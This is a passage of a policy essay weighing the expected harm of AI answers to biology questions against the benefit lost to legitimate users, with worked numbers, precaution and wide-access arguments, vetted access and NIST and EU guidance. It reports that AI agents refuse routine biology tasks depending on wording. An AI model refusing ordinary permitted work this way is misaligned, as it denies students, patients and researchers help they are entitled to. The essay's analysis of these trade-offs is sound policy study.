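Suppose, for illustration, that *q* and *r* are one in a million each and *H* is $10 trillion, a little less than a tenth of the world's annual output. The expected harm is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹³ = $10 per request. If *r* is ten times lower, the expected harm is $1. If a restriction costs legitimate users an average of $3 in lost time and progress, the company should restrict the class when the expected harm is $10 and answer when it is $1.

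Nobody can tell the two cases apart. An *r* of one in a million means that a person who sent a thousand such requests would raise the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.1%. Trials with beginners measure success at harmless tasks, and estimating *r* from those results takes a long chain of guesses. *q* is no better known. The earlier filter example assumed ten malicious requests in a million, and using that figure here would raise the $10 to $100. *b* is the easiest of the three to measure, because it concerns ordinary people doing legal things, but no company has published an estimate of it.

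A company could also start from the total risk and divide it among requests. In one scenario, Righetti estimated that AI could raise the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% a year. If such an epidemic cost $10 trillion, the increase would add $85 billion a year in expected harm. Spread over 10 billion biology requests, that is $8.50 each. If nearly all the risk came from 100 million of them, it would be about $850 for each of those and almost nothing for the rest. The numbers of requests are invented and Righetti's range is very wide, but the calculation shows why a narrow restriction can prevent much more expected harm per restricted request than a broad one.

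### Different rules for different classes

The next table keeps *q* at one in a million and *H* at $10 trillion, with different assumed values of *r* and *b* for four classes of request.

| Class of request | *r* | Expected harm per request | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 1 in 10 billion | $0.001 | $0.05 | Answer |
| Advanced, but the fallback model serves learners almost as well | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $0.20 | Restrict |
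| Advanced, and learners' projects stall without an answer | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $5 | Answer |
| Closely related to the hardest stage of an attack | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $20 | Restrict |

The two advanced classes carry the same risk but deserve opposite treatment. A company that measured only risk would have to treat them alike.

But judging classes one at a time can understate the risk. In the earlier example of a project with five stages, AI help at one stage added 0.4 expected successes among weak actors, while help at all five added about 312. A company could assess five classes separately, each time assuming the other four stayed restricted, find each one acceptable and open all five. It therefore has to estimate *r* for the whole set of answers it plans to allow.

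The rule also assumes a filter that catches exactly the right class. If a filter catches a share *s* of the harmful requests and blocks a share *f* of the legitimate ones, the comparison becomes *sqrH* against *f*(1 − *q*)*b*. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on both routine biology and hidden threats, found significant refusal rates on the routine tasks and concluded that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology. A filter like that has a high *f* and perhaps a low *s*. A class can therefore be worth restricting with an exact filter but not with the one the company has.

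### The case for precaution

Some harms are so large and permanent that waiting for proof would be reckless. During a dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu, Michael Osterholm and David Relman, two former members of an American biosecurity advisory board, argued that the risk of a pandemic was grave enough, and the benefits unclear enough, to justify censoring the work. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts their argument and observes that discussions of such research usually do the opposite, taking the benefits for granted and asking for evidence of the risks. The German Ethics Council also favoured precaution, which puts the burden of proof on scientists, as *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* explains. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

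Uncertainty about *r* strengthens this case. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten million, one in a hundred million or one in a billion. A guess in the middle of this range is about one in 32 million, which gives an expected harm of $0.32 per request. But the average of the four possibilities is about one in 3.6 million, which gives $2.78. The worst case accounts for most of the average, so someone who uses the middle guess underestimates the expected harm almost ninefold.

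*Gain-of-Function Research* describes the philosopher Steve Clarke's reply to an earlier proposal, in which he asks why cost-benefit analysis should need a precautionary principle to supplement it. A good analysis already includes plausible disasters, as the average above does. One version of the principle, from David Resnik, calls only for "reasonable" measures against serious and plausible harms, and it is hard to decide which measures are reasonable without considering their downsides. If a company treated *H* as infinite, any *r* above zero would justify blocking a question, even one about giraffes.

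Restrictions can be dangerous too. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, written after scientists synthesised horsepox virus, points out that deciding not to pursue a line of research could also pose risks. The reasoning about averages also applies to benefits, since one very valuable amateur project among thousands of modest ones would raise *b*. Precaution is a good reason to take the worst plausible values of *r* seriously, but the assessment should still include *b*.

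*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a compromise used in some industries, which began in British workplace law and sets two risk thresholds. A risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. An AI company could imitate this by multiplying *qrH* by three, for example, which would mean accepting up to $3 in lost benefit to prevent $1 of expected harm. Critics say the system is vague and stifles innovation, though a published multiplier would be less vague than an unexplained safety margin.

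### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access can point to how much good science has done. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) estimated that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy also compared the historical benefits of science with forecasts of the harm from engineered viruses. If there is no risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, faster science is worthwhile as long as it adds less than roughly 0.15% a year to expected mortality. The forecasts Clancy considers the best available are well below that.

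It may also be impossible to restrict only the dangerous parts of science. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too intertwined for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a milder claim, that some AI capabilities serve both weapons development and medical research, which makes it difficult to restrict the weapons work without hampering the medical research.

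Fairness and education are also reasons against broad restrictions. Such restrictions most burden people who have nobody else to ask. They also lead people to see ordinary biology as suspect, and some of the students they discourage might have become scientists who work on the next vaccine.

Clancy's own results provide the best reply, because they depend on whose forecasts one believes once the model includes a small chance that new technology ends civilisation. In a tournament on long-term risks, specialists' forecasts implied an annual risk of death from the new dangers 20 times as high as superforecasters' did, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high. If one uses the specialists' figures and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, one version of the model implies that speeding up science does more harm than good. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.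 Their forecasts were also closest to the results of the Active Site trial, though predicting how many beginners can clone a gene is very different from predicting the end of civilisation.

Clancy's estimate also covers science as a whole, and professionals do most of it. A filter with a good fallback removes only the difference between two models' answers, so nobody can use the 70-fold return as a value for *b*. As for fairness, poor people would probably also suffer most in a pandemic. The case for wide access is very strong for school biology, good for advanced learning where *b* is high, and weak for answers close to the hardest stage of an attack.

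### The case for defenders and vetted users

A company can also give its best biology help to people who protect others. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" those who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of tools such as outbreak detection and screening for DNA orders. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies a similar idea to specialised tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Under its framework, access depends on both the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. NTI adds that managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool.

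In the decision rule, vetting lowers *q*. The riskiest class in the table has an expected harm of $100 and a lost benefit of $20, so the company should answer vetted users if vetting cuts *q* to less than a fifth of its value for the public. Defensive work can also reduce *H*. If better detection reduced the damage from an epidemic by 1%, it would lower the expected harm from every request, including requests to open-weight models. An individual user's *b* doesn't include this benefit.

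But the anthrax letters show that credentials do not guarantee a low *q*, and someone has to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI invites applications from academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and "mission-driven" organisations, and other qualified research teams whose projects have a clear public benefit. A community laboratory that tracks disease in local birds might qualify, but a member who wants to understand their own illness would not. The people who get access also tend to have the best alternatives already. Selective access is a sensible way to open subjects that are too risky for the general public, but it doesn't justify closing other subjects to the public.

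Developers of specialised biological tools do not seem to restrict access to riskier tools more tightly. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,107 such tools from 76 countries, which found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The formula adds everyone's gains and losses together. The person who loses *b* may be a student who wanted help with a project, while *H* would fall on people all over the world, many of whom have never used a chatbot and had no say in the decision. The company that sets the rule bears only a small part of either loss. It would notice if subscribers cancelled or a scandal damaged its reputation, but not if a patient gave up without complaining.

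Measuring *b* in dollars also gives more weight to people with more money. If researchers ask people what an answer is worth to them, a consultant will name a higher price than an unemployed patient who needs it more. Researchers could count hours lost or projects abandoned instead, but they could not compare those counts directly with *H*.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* compares how well different safeguards distinguish between requests, given a limit on how much legitimate access they may restrict. This avoids assigning a value to either the benefit or the risk, and it would help a company choose between two filters. But somebody still has to set the limit, and the paper uses test questions and doesn't claim that any filter reduces real-world risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* rightly describes the acceptable level of risk as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms", so biologists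 and engineers have no special authority to set it alone.

### Waiting for evidence

The rule is written for a single decision, but a company that hosts its own model can decide again next year. Suppose that restricting a class costs legitimate users $2 per request. There is a 10% chance that *r* is one in a million and a 90% chance that it is one in a hundred million, so the expected harm is either $10 or $0.10 per request, and $1.09 on average. Suppose also that research will settle the question in a year. After that, the company restricts the class if *r* turns out to be high and answers if it is low, which costs an average of $0.29 per request. Over five years with equal numbers of requests, the average costs (expected harm plus lost benefit) are:

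| Policy | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Answer now on a hosted model, then follow the evidence | $0.45 |
| Restrict or withhold for a year, then follow the evidence | $0.63 |
| Release the weights now | $1.09 |
| Restrict permanently | $2.00 |

A company with a hosted model should answer now and tighten the rule later if necessary. A developer who plans to release the weights should wait a year, even though the risk and the benefit are the same, because it can't act on evidence that arrives after the release. If the chance of a high *r* were above about 19%, the company with the hosted model should start with a restriction too. Anthropic did this in June, then loosened the filter in August.

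In this example, evidence that settles the value of *r* lowers the cost by $0.80 per request, or $80 million a year for a class with 100 million annual requests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. No real trial could settle *r* so neatly, but even partial evidence could easily pay for itself.

Released weights may also be riskier from the start. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because people can copy and modify them. But once a good open-weight model is available, both *r* and *b* fall for every hosted model that is no better.

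A company that hosts its model can change its rules, but it cannot take back an answer it has already given or undo an epidemic. A restriction can have lasting effects too, since a beginner who gives up because of it may not come back after it is lifted. In the post for METR, Righetti also recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use gives companies time to reduce false positives. A company could follow this advice by testing a filter on a small share of users while still answering everyone else.

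### What official guidance requires

The American guidance that comes closest to the decision rule is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft from the federal standards agency. NIST recommends that developers:

- consider the costs and benefits of planned safeguards, in words and in numbers;
- measure the risk of a model relative to tools that malicious people already have;
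- revise safeguards when circumstances change, for example when expected benefits increase;
- leave a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain.

NIST also warns that developers have very few options for reversing a release once the weights are widely available. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the guidance on weighing benefits, though it had wanted more (CDT, 2025). But the records that NIST suggests developers keep on this point cover how they chose their safeguards and why those are adequate, so a developer could follow the advice without recording what users lost.

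The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, gives benefits a smaller role. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers sort models into risk tiers, mainly by capability, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The criteria for acceptability don't include benefits. The introductory principles encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but they also endorse the precautionary principle. The chapter compares models with the alternatives only in its security commitment, which exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for download.

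Even when official bodies and policy researchers count benefits, they tend to count those to medicine and industry. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that excessive regulation could slow American "biomedical and AI innovation", and that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. An evening class or a patient's better understanding of a test result would count for very little in either calculation.

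The White House released a new policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI, and that a group from several agencies will monitor developments. The government can still act later, but for now the policy leaves companies to decide which questions their models answer.

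Regulators would have trouble getting firm numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common risk thresholds for AI companies and found the public evidence on biology too thin to support one. They had more data for their model of cyberattacks, but they set the defensive benefits of AI to zero there and acknowledged this as a limitation. When they assumed that AI defences offset 75% of the added harm from everyday attacks such as phishing, their estimate fell from about $68 billion to $31 billion a year. They had to do this calculation to learn that counting the benefit did not change their conclusion, since the lower estimate was still far above their threshold.

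For biology, a developer could start with what lay users lose when answers are blocked, since that is the easiest part of the comparison to measure. The European code lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a model's effects. A company that has signed the code could use these methods to ask patients, teachers and community laboratories which blocked answers they needed most.
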